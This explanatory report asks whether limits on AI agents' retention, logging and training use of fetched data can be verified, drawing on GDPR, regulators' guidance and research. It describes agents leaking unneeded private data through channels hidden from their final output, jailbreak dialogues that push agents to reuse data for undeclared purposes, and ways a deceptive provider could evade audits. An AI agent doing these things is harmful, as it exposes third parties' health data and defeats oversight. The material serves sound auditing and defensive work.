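# Can limits on what AI agents do with retrieved data be verified?

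## Where an agent's retrieved data goes, and what verifying a limit on it means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in steps. It might search a mailbox, open a file or read a web page, then choose its next step based on what it finds. The information it fetches is its retrieved data. People who connect an agent to their accounts usually expect it to use this data only for the task. Data protection law has a similar principle, purpose limitation, which bars anyone who collects data for a stated purpose from using it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Checking that everyone involved kept to the limit is much harder than stating it, partly because a single task can leave copies of the data with many companies.

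*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots" as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI offers them for tasks such as scheduling meetings, according to the CBS News article *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Suppose a patient asks such an agent to move a medical appointment. The agent searches her mailbox and opens an email from the clinic. The email gives the date, the department and a booking reference, and ends with a note that her sister Ana, who is on dialysis, will drive her home.

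Ana has no account with the agent's maker and has not agreed to anything. *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, by the campaign group Privacy International, covers people in her position with its question about what happens to "your family's data" once an agent can read a user's email and calendar.

### The copies one email can leave

Several companies may handle the email before the appointment is moved. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, divides a model service into layers by who controls each one. The inference provider runs the model and the infrastructure that serves it. The application developer writes the code that assembles each prompt, and resellers or gateways may relay traffic between the two.

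The email first goes into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next step. The developer's code controls what goes in and usually includes the whole message, since nobody knows which line matters until the model has read it. Many agents resend the accumulated context at every step, so a ten-step task can send Ana's diagnosis to the provider's servers nearly ten times.

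Providers speed up this repetition with a prompt cache. They keep the intermediate numbers the model computed from a text, so a later request with the same opening takes less computation. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it may store these numbers, encrypted, on the machines that run the model, and that it does not keep them past a 24-hour expiry.

A developer who wants a choice of models may send requests through a router such as OpenRouter, which adds another company to the path. OpenRouter says it does not store prompts or responses unless the customer opts in (to logging for debugging, for example) or a prompt appears to contain child sexual abuse material. The providers it forwards requests to have their own retention policies. If a customer opts out of training, OpenRouter does not send their requests to providers that train on prompts, but it notes that this setting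 does not affect what OpenRouter itself does with them.

The inference provider can store the email in its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI generates these logs by default for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain the prompts and responses themselves. Anthropic also introduced 30-day retention for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

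Other copies exist because they make the agent more useful. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) separates an agent's short-term memory, which lasts for one cycle of work, from long-term memory, which carries facts across sessions and can build into a profile of the user. For example, an agent might save "Sister Ana drives, is on dialysis." The application's developer runs this memory and gives the user some controls over it, but each control affects only some of the copies. According to OpenAI, disconnecting a Google account from ChatGPT does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories, and deleting the remembered information does not delete past chats.

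A search index can hold the text before anyone makes a request. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets workplace administrators have selected content indexed in advance. The indexing can continue for other authorised users after one employee disconnects. If the patient had used a work account with such an index, her employer's administrator would have controlled the connection, and OpenAI would have held the index.

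Developers also record traces (the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) to find out why a task went wrong. The AEPD calls such activity logs "shadow memory" and warns that they can gather data about third parties unrelated to the purpose of the processing. Ana is one of these third parties. The trace belongs to the developer, though a monitoring company the developer pays may store it.

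To change the booking, the agent has to contact the clinic's system, and perhaps a calendar and a map service. When ChatGPT uses an outside app, OpenAI may share relevant parts of the conversation with it, and relevant memories where the settings permit. The app's provider then handles that data under its own terms. In *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke interprets the Spanish guidance to mean that a call to an outside tool may be a partial disclosure with its own legal significance.

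Every operator named so far probably makes backups, which it or its cloud supplier controls. An entry removed from the live system can remain in a backup until the operator overwrites that backup.

The last possible destination is a training set, which the company that develops the model controls. According to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026), most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Email that an agent fetches may fall under a narrower rule. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Gmail account, except for conversations the user submits as feedback, text the user pastes in, and data "included in ChatGPT's response". The last exception applies if the agent reports that it has moved the appointment and that Ana can still drive, because that response includes part of the email. The user can prevent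 this training by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, but Ana can't change that setting.

### Three claims that can come apart

Promises about this data usually amount to one of three claims. "Not retained" means no copy remains after the task ends, or after a stated period following it. "Not logged" means no operator wrote the content into its activity records, such as debugging traces or abuse-monitoring logs. "Not used for training" means no one used the content to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

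One of these can hold while another fails. Under its default terms for developers, OpenAI has not trained on their data since March 2023 unless they opt in, but it logs the data and keeps it for up to 30 days. If a customer has its Zero Data Retention control, OpenAI leaves their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. However, some features fall outside the control, and the one that stores conversations may still keep the text until someone deletes it, even though the text isn't in those logs.

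According to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, a provider that does not retain data is also unable to train on it. This follows from OpenRouter's strict definition, under which the provider stores nothing for any period of time, but not from a promise to delete data within 30 days. A company could train on a log in the second week, delete it in the fourth, and truthfully report that the log is gone. Some of the text might still remain in the model, because models can memorise their training data, as Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*.

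### Why a missing copy is hard to prove

All three are claims that something did not happen. The verifier, meaning whoever wants to check, normally has no access to the systems where it would have happened. Zhou and colleagues describe a boundary where the customer hands data to the provider and gets back claims about what was run. Some of the 50 defences they evaluated use cryptography or special hardware to protect data from the provider itself, including hardware that can attest to the software it is running. Customers cannot adopt any of these defences without the provider's cooperation.

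Digital copying also leaves the original unchanged, so the clinic's email looks the same in the patient's mailbox however many companies have copied it. A stored copy may never affect what the agent does. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), a paper on attacks that persist between an agent's sessions, distinguishes the information that survives a session from the part the model later reads. A note about Ana could stay in storage for years without reaching the model, and the agent's answers would not reveal it.

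An agent can leak data even when its final output shows no sign of it. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that returned a faultless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which only had to verify something. They identified seven channels through which data can escape and measured three of them at scale, using 1,000 invented scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. In the multi-agent set-ups, 27.2% of runs exposed unneeded private data in the final output. The figure rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and shared memory were included, so an auditor who read only the output would have missed the exposure in roughly four runs out of ten. The models date from 2024, and most of the exposure was to other agents in the same system, which is a breach of data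 minimisation more than a leak to outsiders, but an auditor who reads only the output would miss exposure through internal channels in either case.

The problem has no general solution when the operator is dishonest. Garg and colleagues note that a company cannot, in general, prove to a user that it deleted her data, because it could have made a secret copy first. They mention exceptions in special cases, such as when the company's storage has a known limit or the data is held in quantum form.

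### A comparison between two runs

Computer security has a precise definition of what it means for a piece of information to have no effect, called noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) takes the definition from earlier work by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who gave it that name. They defined it for systems in which some users have high security clearances and others have low ones. Such a system satisfies noninterference if removing every command of the high-clearance users would change nothing that the low-clearance users observe.

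For an agent, the secret command becomes the fetching of a record. Let T be the set of all runs the system could produce, and let obs(t) be everything that other people can observe in run t and after it. The requirement is then:

for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T that does not fetch the record and has obs(t′) = obs(t).

After the task, what others can observe should be the same whether or not the agent fetched the record. This is too strict for the whole email, since the clinic has to learn that the appointment has moved. It suits the line about Ana much better, because the agent could have moved the appointment without that line, so nothing others see should depend on it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so in practice the test has to compare the probabilities of different observations rather than a single pair of outputs.

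If the "others" in this test are only outsiders, a copy that sits unused on the provider's disk passes. Garg and colleagues define deletion so that such a copy fails. They compare a real world, in which a user hands over data and later has it deleted, with an ideal one in which she never handed it over, and they require both the company's memory and its communication with third parties to be the same in each, or nearly so. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this rules out many real systems in which information passes between users. For example, moving one patient's appointment in a clinic's calendar frees a slot that the next patient can see. Their alternative separates deletion from privacy, so that a system can meet the deletion requirement without hiding that the data was ever there.

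Every version of noninterference compares runs with one another, which limits what a trace of one run can establish. Some rules apply to one run at a time, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example "Never write to the network after reading a file", and anyone with a complete trace can look for a forbidden write. Noninterference can't be checked this way. Suppose that a month after the appointment, Ana receives an advertisement for meals suited to kidney patients. The record of that delivery may look the same whether the advertiser learned of her illness from the email or sent the advertisement to everyone in her district. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened if the email had never mentioned her. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, makes the general point that requirements about information flow "cannot be judged in terms of individual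 system executions".

A system can follow a design that satisfies the policy and still violate the policy. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy. A version that always outputs the secret does only what the design allowed, but it violates the policy. A verifier who has approved a specification therefore still has to examine the system that the operator runs.

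An outsider can make the comparison by experiment. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether providers' prompt caches let one customer learn about another's prompts. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same opening from another and measured the delay before the first word of the reply. They compared 250 such delays with 250 for entirely new prompts. If the provider had stored nothing that affected the timing, the two sets would follow the same distribution. The researchers counted a difference as real only if one that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million trials. In September and October 2024 they found caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results.

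The same study found no caching at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had publicly announced the feature, so a negative result proves little. A cache can exist without producing a measurable difference in speed, and an ordinary log would not affect response times. Tests of this kind can refute a claim of noninterference when many repeated runs show a difference too large to be chance. To confirm the claim, a tester would have to check every possible run and every way a copy might be revealed, and no outside tester can do either.

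### Four questions to ask of any method

Methods of checking differ in what they can see and whom they have to trust. Four questions bring out the differences.

- Who does the checking? The patient can look through her chats and saved memories, and a company's administrator can sometimes see records of what went to outside apps. A regulator can demand documents. Ana may not even know that an agent read about her.
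- What evidence does the verifier see? It might be a trace, a contract, response times or a signed statement from hardware. It might also be silence: a canary token, a fake secret that alerts its owner when someone uses it, gives no signal if a copy merely sits in storage. Evidence from one operator also leaves the copies held by the others unexamined.
- Which of the three claims does the evidence support? The timing test bears on retention, and only on retention in a cache. It has no bearing on whether anyone trained on the prompt.
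- Does the method assume an honest, careless or deceptive operator? The deletion framework of Garg and colleagues is for an honest company that wants to know whether its own procedures work. The timing test of Gu and colleagues can catch a careless provider, but a deceptive one could defeat it by delaying the replies that come from its cache.

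## What data protection law requires of agents that fetch data

Purpose limitation dates from the early 1970s, when governments and companies were moving paper files onto computers. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices. One of its five principles was that people must have a way to stop information obtained about them for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned this idea into two rules in its 1980 privacy guidelines. An organisation should state its purposes no later than when it collects the data. It should then use the data only for those purposes or compatible ones, unless the person consents or the law authorises another use.

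The EU adopted both rules in a 1995 directive and carried them over into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

This duty falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. The patient who asked an agent to move her appointment is not a controller, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption does not cover companies that supply the tools for them. A company that offers an agent to consumers and decides what data is kept and what else happens to it is normally a controller. It therefore also has duties to the patient's sister Ana, although she has never dealt with the company. If an employer provides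 the agent, the employer is normally the controller and the agent's supplier is its processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf.

### Stating the purpose

A purpose has to be specific enough to tell whether a given use falls within it. In a 2013 joint opinion, the EU's data protection regulators gave examples of wording that is usually too vague, including "improving users' experience", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". An instruction to an agent such as "Move my appointment" would easily be specific enough, but "Help me manage my email" is much harder to apply, since almost anything an agent could do with a mailbox might count as help.

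The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations could set purposes too broadly in order to cover every operation an agent might perform. The ICO wants a separate purpose for each stage of processing, such as developing a system and running it. It also expects that agents themselves will reuse information collected for a different purpose or seek out new information without the person's knowledge. Suppose the patient's agent avoids Mondays because an older email mentions that Ana has dialysis then. The new date suits everyone, but the agent has used information about Ana's medical treatment for a purpose that neither sister gave it. The ICO says the organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously,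 because an agent is not a legal entity.

A company can also list several purposes from the start. If it states that it collects retrieved data to carry out tasks, fix faults and train models, training is one of the original purposes and the rule on further use does not apply. The company still needs a legal basis for each purpose, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. It must also inform the people the data describes. If it did not get the data from them, Article 14 normally gives it at most a month to do so. An exception applies where informing people would take disproportionate effort, and a company whose agent has read a mailbox containing many other people's names would probably rely on it.

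### Four other uses of one email

If the company stated only the original task, any other use has to be compatible with it. Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider at least these factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive, as health data is
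- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.

The controller can skip this test if the person has consented to the new use. The patient can consent for herself, but not for Ana.

Debugging probably passes. If the agent booked the wrong department, a developer who reads the trace is trying to repair the service the patient asked for, so the two purposes are closely linked. The EU's Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer records into a test database after a server fault. The Court held that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with Digi's original purpose for collecting the records, which was to carry out its customers' contracts, but that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the testing required.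 Digi had failed to delete it, and a hacker accessed the details of about 322,000 people and reported the flaw. A developer who follows the judgment would delete the trace once the fault was fixed, and could remove Ana's diagnosis before anyone read it, since it is unlikely to explain a booking error.

Abuse detection has a weaker link to the appointment, because it protects the service and other people more than it helps the patient. But most users would expect some checking, and the GDPR's recitals recognise preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests. The consequences depend on how the provider checks. An automatic scan that keeps only suspicious requests affects Ana very little. It is harder to justify a 30-day archive, readable by staff, of every email that any agent fetched.

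The patient may be glad that personalisation lets her agent remember who drives her home, and she can delete the memory if she isn't. But her sister Ana has no relationship with the company, and a lasting record of Ana's illness now sits in an account she can't see. The agent could serve the patient equally well by saving "sister can drive" without the dialysis.

Training a general model does worst. It doesn't help move the appointment, and Ana would have no reason to expect it. The data concerns her health, and the consequences are hard to reverse because a model can memorise some of its training text. Filters that remove names and diagnoses would help, but they would have to work on informal messages, where a diagnosis may take up only half a sentence.

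A use that passes this test can still be unlawful. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, even for a use that is compatible under Article 6(4), unless an exception applies, such as the explicit consent of the person the data describes. The agent therefore needs an exception from the moment it opens the email. The ICO expects explicit consent to be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, which nobody has offered Ana.

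### Fetching less and keeping it for less time

An agent cannot misuse data it never fetches. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary for the purpose. For the appointment, this might mean letting the agent search only for recent messages from the clinic. A stricter design would have the search tool return only the date, department and booking reference from the message.

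The ICO concludes that organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It compares this to least privilege, the security practice of giving each user or program only the access it needs. Many of the people and organisations it consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent could read for each purpose. Others preferred to give agents wide access from the start, because context helps them perform better. The ICO says it is unclear which technical measures will allow agents to do their work while processing data appropriately.

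Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, the controller may keep personal data in identifiable form for no longer than its purposes require. The regulation sets no number of days, so copies of the same email can have different deadlines if they serve different purposes. The copy in the agent's working context has served its purpose once the clinic confirms the new date, but a copy in a trace under investigation can stay until the developer has fixed the fault.

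Such deadlines are harder to keep when an agent has long-term memory. In its February 2026 guidance, Spain's AEPD describes two extremes for arranging an agent's memory. At one extreme, everything goes into a single store and the agent decides what to use each time. At the other, the organisation divides the memory by processing activity, then by case and by user. A clinic that ran its own booking agent could keep bookings apart from billing and one patient's case apart from another's. In the AEPD's example, an agent should not be able to access login details that a user supplied for one purpose when a different task requires a login.

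Separated memory is also easier to check. With a single store, whether the agent respects a limit depends on what the model reads in each run, so an auditor would have to examine every run. If the stores are separate and the access controls work, the billing task cannot open the booking notes, and the auditor can inspect the permissions instead. This inspection can show that one task could not read another's memory, but it cannot detect copies that the operator keeps elsewhere.

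The AEPD wants stored information kept to the minimum the agent needs to operate, and the measures it lists include strict retention periods, a selective no-log policy and switching memory off. It sees both benefits and risks in activity logs. Logs let an organisation trace and audit what an agent did, and they deter abuse. But they can also become what the AEPD calls "hyper-surveillance" of users, and someone may reuse them for another purpose, such as adjusting language models. The danger is greater when several activities share one model, because the model's logs then collect prompts about all of them, and greater still when an outside company runs that model. An organisation that keeps detailed logs to show that it respected a purpose has therefore created another collection of data to which the same purpose applies. It may still have to keep logs, because the EU's AI Act requires them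 for high-risk systems.

The AEPD's guidance is for organisations that use agents, and doesn't cover home use or the development of language models. A hospital or an employer can apply it directly. The patient's personal agent is outside its scope, although the GDPR's principles still bind the company that provides the agent.

### Contracts and the duty to demonstrate compliance

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller to have a binding contract with each processor that handles the clinic's email. If the company behind the patient's agent rents its model from an inference provider, the contract must require the provider to process the data only on documented instructions and to delete or return it when the service ends. The provider needs authorisation before it brings in subcontractors, and it must place the same data protection obligations on them. It must also allow audits and supply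 the information needed to demonstrate compliance.

A processor that decides its own purposes for processing data counts as a controller for that processing. If the inference provider trained its own model on Ana's email without instructions, it would break the contract and would also need its own legal basis for the training. The agent's developer would still have to find out that the training had happened.

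Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires the controller to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on claims that followed a hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, which exposed the data of millions of people. It held that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate, rather than the people whose data had leaked having to prove they were inadequate.

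Companies demonstrate compliance largely with documents, such as records of their processing activities, risk assessments, contracts, retention schedules and access rules. These describe how a company intends its systems to work. A developer's schedule for deleting traces after 30 days is evidence about the traces it covers, but it would look the same if an engineer had exported a batch of them to another team in the second week. This gap between documents and practice resembles the one Clarkson and Schneider described between an approved specification and the system an operator runs.

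The law also requires less than proof that nothing happened. The GDPR requires technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, and in the Bulgarian case the Court held that a leak does not by itself show that the measures were inappropriate. A company can therefore comply with its security duties and still lose a copy of the email. It can also have complete documents while someone inside the company breaks the rules in them. The documents are still useful as evidence, because a false statement is easier to punish than a missing one, and a regulator with inspection powers can compare the definite statements in them with what is on the company's servers.

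Under Article 15, Ana may ask a company whether it holds data about her, for what purpose, for how long and who has received it, but she needs to know which company to ask. The company both searches for the data and writes the answer, so if it replies that it holds nothing, she cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly or skipped the logs. If the company cannot tell which "Ana" in its records she is, it does not have to collect more information just to identify her, although she can provide details to help it.

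### Rules elsewhere and a pending change in the EU

UK law keeps the same principle. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of further uses that automatically count as compatible with the original purpose. The list includes detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, but not model training. California's Consumer Privacy Act allows a business to collect, use and keep personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so much depends on what a company promised. A company that trains on retrieved email after promising not to has deceived its customers, but one that made no promise is harder to pursue. In 2024 the FTC warned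 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. None of the GDPR changes has become law. The part of the package that concerns the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on the data part on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). It rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the Council and Parliament can negotiate only after that.

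The Council's text would add an article confirming that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest. Cornelißen points out that many companies already rely on this basis for training, although its legality is disputed. On his reading, a company would still have to balance its interest against those of the people affected, and they could object. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb is far more critical of the article. It argues that the law would simply assume that the company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties.

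Even the reading more generous to companies concerns the legal basis, which is separate from purpose limitation. A company may have a legitimate interest in training models and still hold a particular email for a purpose incompatible with training. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an earlier draft from June, left the GDPR's other requirements and principles in place. Under that wording, a company that had fetched the clinic's email only to move an appointment would still have to show that training on it was compatible with that purpose.

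The June draft also covers sensitive data such as Ana's diagnosis. It would permit sensitive data that incidentally remains in training material, if the company tried to keep it out and removed it where possible once found. This permission would not cover sensitive data that an AI system acquires directly while in use, as an agent would when it read the line about dialysis. The final law may differ on this point.

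Scientific research is a possible way around the compatibility test. The GDPR already treats further use for research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place, and a Council of the EU note on the Omnibus would make it explicit that no additional test is needed. Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection regulators, set out six factors for deciding what counts as research, and a controller whose project does not meet all of them has to justify calling it research. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's broader definition could let large companies present commercial AI development as research. If the definition were read that way, a company might reuse retrieved data for training without having to explain how training relates to the original task, though the rules on legal basis and health data would still apply.

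Website owners have also begun to express purpose limits. In September 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced content signals. These are short lines in robots.txt, the file that contains a site's instructions to automated visitors. A site can use them to allow AI systems to draw on its pages for answers but not for training. Cloudflare added a refusal of training by default to the robots.txt files it manages, which cover more than 3.8 million domains. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. The group missed its first target of August 2025, and its documents were still drafts in early 2026. Cloudflare describes its signals as preferences, not technical barriers. The request for a page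 is the same whether the visitor will use the text once or store it for training, so the site's owner can't tell from the request whether the visitor obeyed. The June draft of the Omnibus would give the signals some legal weight, because respect for technical indications of this kind would be one consideration when a company balances its interests against people's rights. Ordinary email has no comparable standard, so the clinic could not attach such a signal to its message.

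### The Irish regulator's agreement on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 December 2026, it reported on several weeks of talks with some of them about agents. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private message services, but have now committed not to.

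The Data Protection Commission (DPC) holds that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR and is "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". Non-users include people like Ana, and the DPC adds that they probably do not know an agent is involved. The DPC did not set out its reasoning article by article, but its conclusion matches what the compatibility factors suggest for the clinic's email.

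The agreement is narrower for sensitive data in general, which an agent might also find in a health app or stored file. Several companies have committed not to train on sensitive data, and talks with others continue. The DPC also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, which helps the patient but not Ana.

The commitments cover only one of the three claims about retrieved data, that it is "not used for training". A company could honor the commitments and still log the clinic's email or hold it for months. The DPC has not published a definition of private communications, so it is uncertain whether the commitments cover, for example, a line from an email repeated in an agent's reply or a summary of one held in its memory. This matters because OpenAI makes an exception for Gmail text that appears in a ChatGPT response. The DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot compare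 each one's terms with what it promised.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it would "work to ensure that these commitments are upheld" and take further action where necessary, but it did not explain how it will check them. It was more specific in an earlier case about public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused its plan to train on those posts in June 2024 after the DPC raised concerns, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*. When Meta went ahead in 2025, it had to report to the DPC by October on whether its improvements were still in place, according to Agence Europe. The DPC has announced no such deadline for the companies that make agents, and even if it did, the report would be the company's own account of what went into its training data.

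## Checking an agent's steps and memory against a declared purpose

The commitments that the Irish regulator obtained concern what companies do with data after an agent has fetched it. Other checks can begin earlier, while the agent is choosing which emails to open, what to send to each tool and what to save. For these checks, a request such as "move my appointment" must first be turned into a statement of purpose that a program can test.

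### Labels, workflows and plans

One approach is to label each data item with the purposes for which people may use it, as in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems* (Byun and Li, 2008). An item can have several allowed purposes, and a privacy officer can prohibit specific purposes. A clinic might let its staff use a phone number for treatment and scheduling but prohibit marketing. Staff then have to state a purpose each time they request the number, and the database compares that purpose with the label.

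How well labels protect data depends partly on how much data each one covers. If the clinic's email has a single label that allows its use for scheduling, an agent that retrieves the email in order to move the appointment also gets the line about Ana's dialysis. A separate label on each sentence would protect her, but email arrives without such labels, so somebody would have to write them.

The purpose stated in the request is harder to check. A system can limit who may state which purpose. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) describes a system that checks the stated purpose against attributes of the requester and the context, so a receptionist might be able to claim scheduling but not research. The system doesn't check what the receptionist does with the number afterwards. Agents make this problem worse because a model can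 read an email for an approved purpose and use the same text for something else one step later.

*Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, proposed using workflows to make a stated purpose more concrete. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) treats a purpose as a set of linked tasks that achieve it when completed. The framework checks whether the user may perform this action on this data for this purpose, and whether the user can still achieve the purpose. A request to read a patient's file for an appointment that the clinic has cancelled would fail the second check. This works for written office procedures, but an AI agent chooses each step based on what it has just read, so its developer often cannot list the steps in advance.

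Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, object that earlier methods assume someone has already labelled each action with its purpose. They instead define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Their example is a hospital doctor who sends a patient's record, including an X-ray, to a private practice that he owns. He says he wanted a diagnosis, but he also stood to profit. If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, he can't have done so for treatment, because the practice only analyses X-rays. If the X-ray already made the problem obvious, the referral added nothing to the diagnosis.

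They represent such situations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score r(s, a) for how far action a in state s advances the purpose. Someone who plans only for that purpose chooses actions that maximise the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

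where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later gains count for less. An action is for the purpose if it belongs to such a plan and is not redundant, meaning that the plan would achieve less without it. The action can fail and still qualify, as long as it had some chance of helping.

An auditor can see an agent's actions in a log but not the plan behind them, so the auditor works out every sequence of actions that the permitted purposes could produce and compares these with the log. If the data may be used only for scheduling, a log that no scheduling plan could have produced shows a violation. A log that fits a scheduling plan doesn't prove compliance, because a plan for another purpose might have produced the same log.

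Suppose the patient's agent opens the clinic's ten latest emails, newest first. Its purpose might be to move the appointment, which requires the booking reference and scores 1 when the clinic confirms. Or it might be to build a health profile of the family, which scores 1 for every new medical fact. If the reference appears only in the oldest of the ten emails, a planner with either purpose would open them all, and the two logs would be identical. If the reference is in the newest email, the agent doesn't need the other nine to move the appointment, so opening them counts against its operator. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know what the emails contained as well as which ones the agent opened.

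Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people about how they understand the word "purpose". The answers matched the planning definition much more closely than they matched an older test based only on whether an action furthered the purpose. The researchers also implemented an auditing algorithm, but said it needed further work before organisations with complex policies could use it. Their later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), extended the account from actions to the use of information. That extension suits the agent that avoids Mondays because of Ana's dialysis, since each of its actions is ordinary scheduling and the only problem is the information it used to choose the day.

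Applying the method to a language model raises two problems. First, somebody has to write the scores, which is hard for a request like "help me manage my email". Second, the argument assumes that the agent plans rationally. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier version of the work, makes this explicit. An agent may open nine unnecessary emails because it plans badly, and the log would look the same as if it were collecting medical facts.

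### A monitor for GDPR rules

Recent systems for AI agents mostly test what a program can read from the request or the trace, rather than motive. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that sits between an agent and its model and tools. It turns each run into a list of events, which can be of six types: user messages, replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It then tags events with the categories of data they carry, such as email addresses or health data, and the purposes they serve.

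The agent's developer writes a policy that lists the declared purposes, assigns one to each tool and states which categories each purpose needs. In the example of an online shop, the refund tool belongs to "support", which needs an email address and an order number. The monitor checks four rules at every step:

- Consent: an event may process data for a purpose only after a recorded consent to that purpose, unless the policy treats the purpose as a legitimate interest.
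- Purpose limitation: every purpose attached to an event must be in the declared list.
- Data minimisation: every category in a tool call must be necessary for at least one of that call's purposes.
- Erasure: after someone's erasure request, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

If an event breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it or removes the offending data. Telling the shop's agent "I already consented yesterday" does not satisfy the consent rule, because only the application's own opt-in mechanism can record consent.

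Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 50 ordinary requests and 50 harmless requests that looked suspicious. Half the attacks were reworded versions of a few basic requests, and the other half opened with published jailbreak prompts. The researchers set up the agents not to refuse anything, so that the results would measure only the monitor.

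The attacks on purpose limitation were requests to reuse data for a purpose the policy did not declare, such as analytics. Without a monitor, they succeeded in 8% to 46% of the reworded dialogues, depending on the agent, and in 78% to 100% of the dialogues with jailbreak prompts. Microsoft's Presidio, which scans single messages for personal data, barely reduced the jailbreak success rates. C-Trace blocked every violation of all four rules and raised no false alarms.

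That perfect score assumes the monitor labels all the data correctly. Kahani and colleagues describe it as a check of the rules' logic, not a guarantee for real deployments. When they randomly removed 10% of the category labels, up to 12% of violations got through, and when they removed 50%, up to 60% did. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms on up to 16% of harmless requests.

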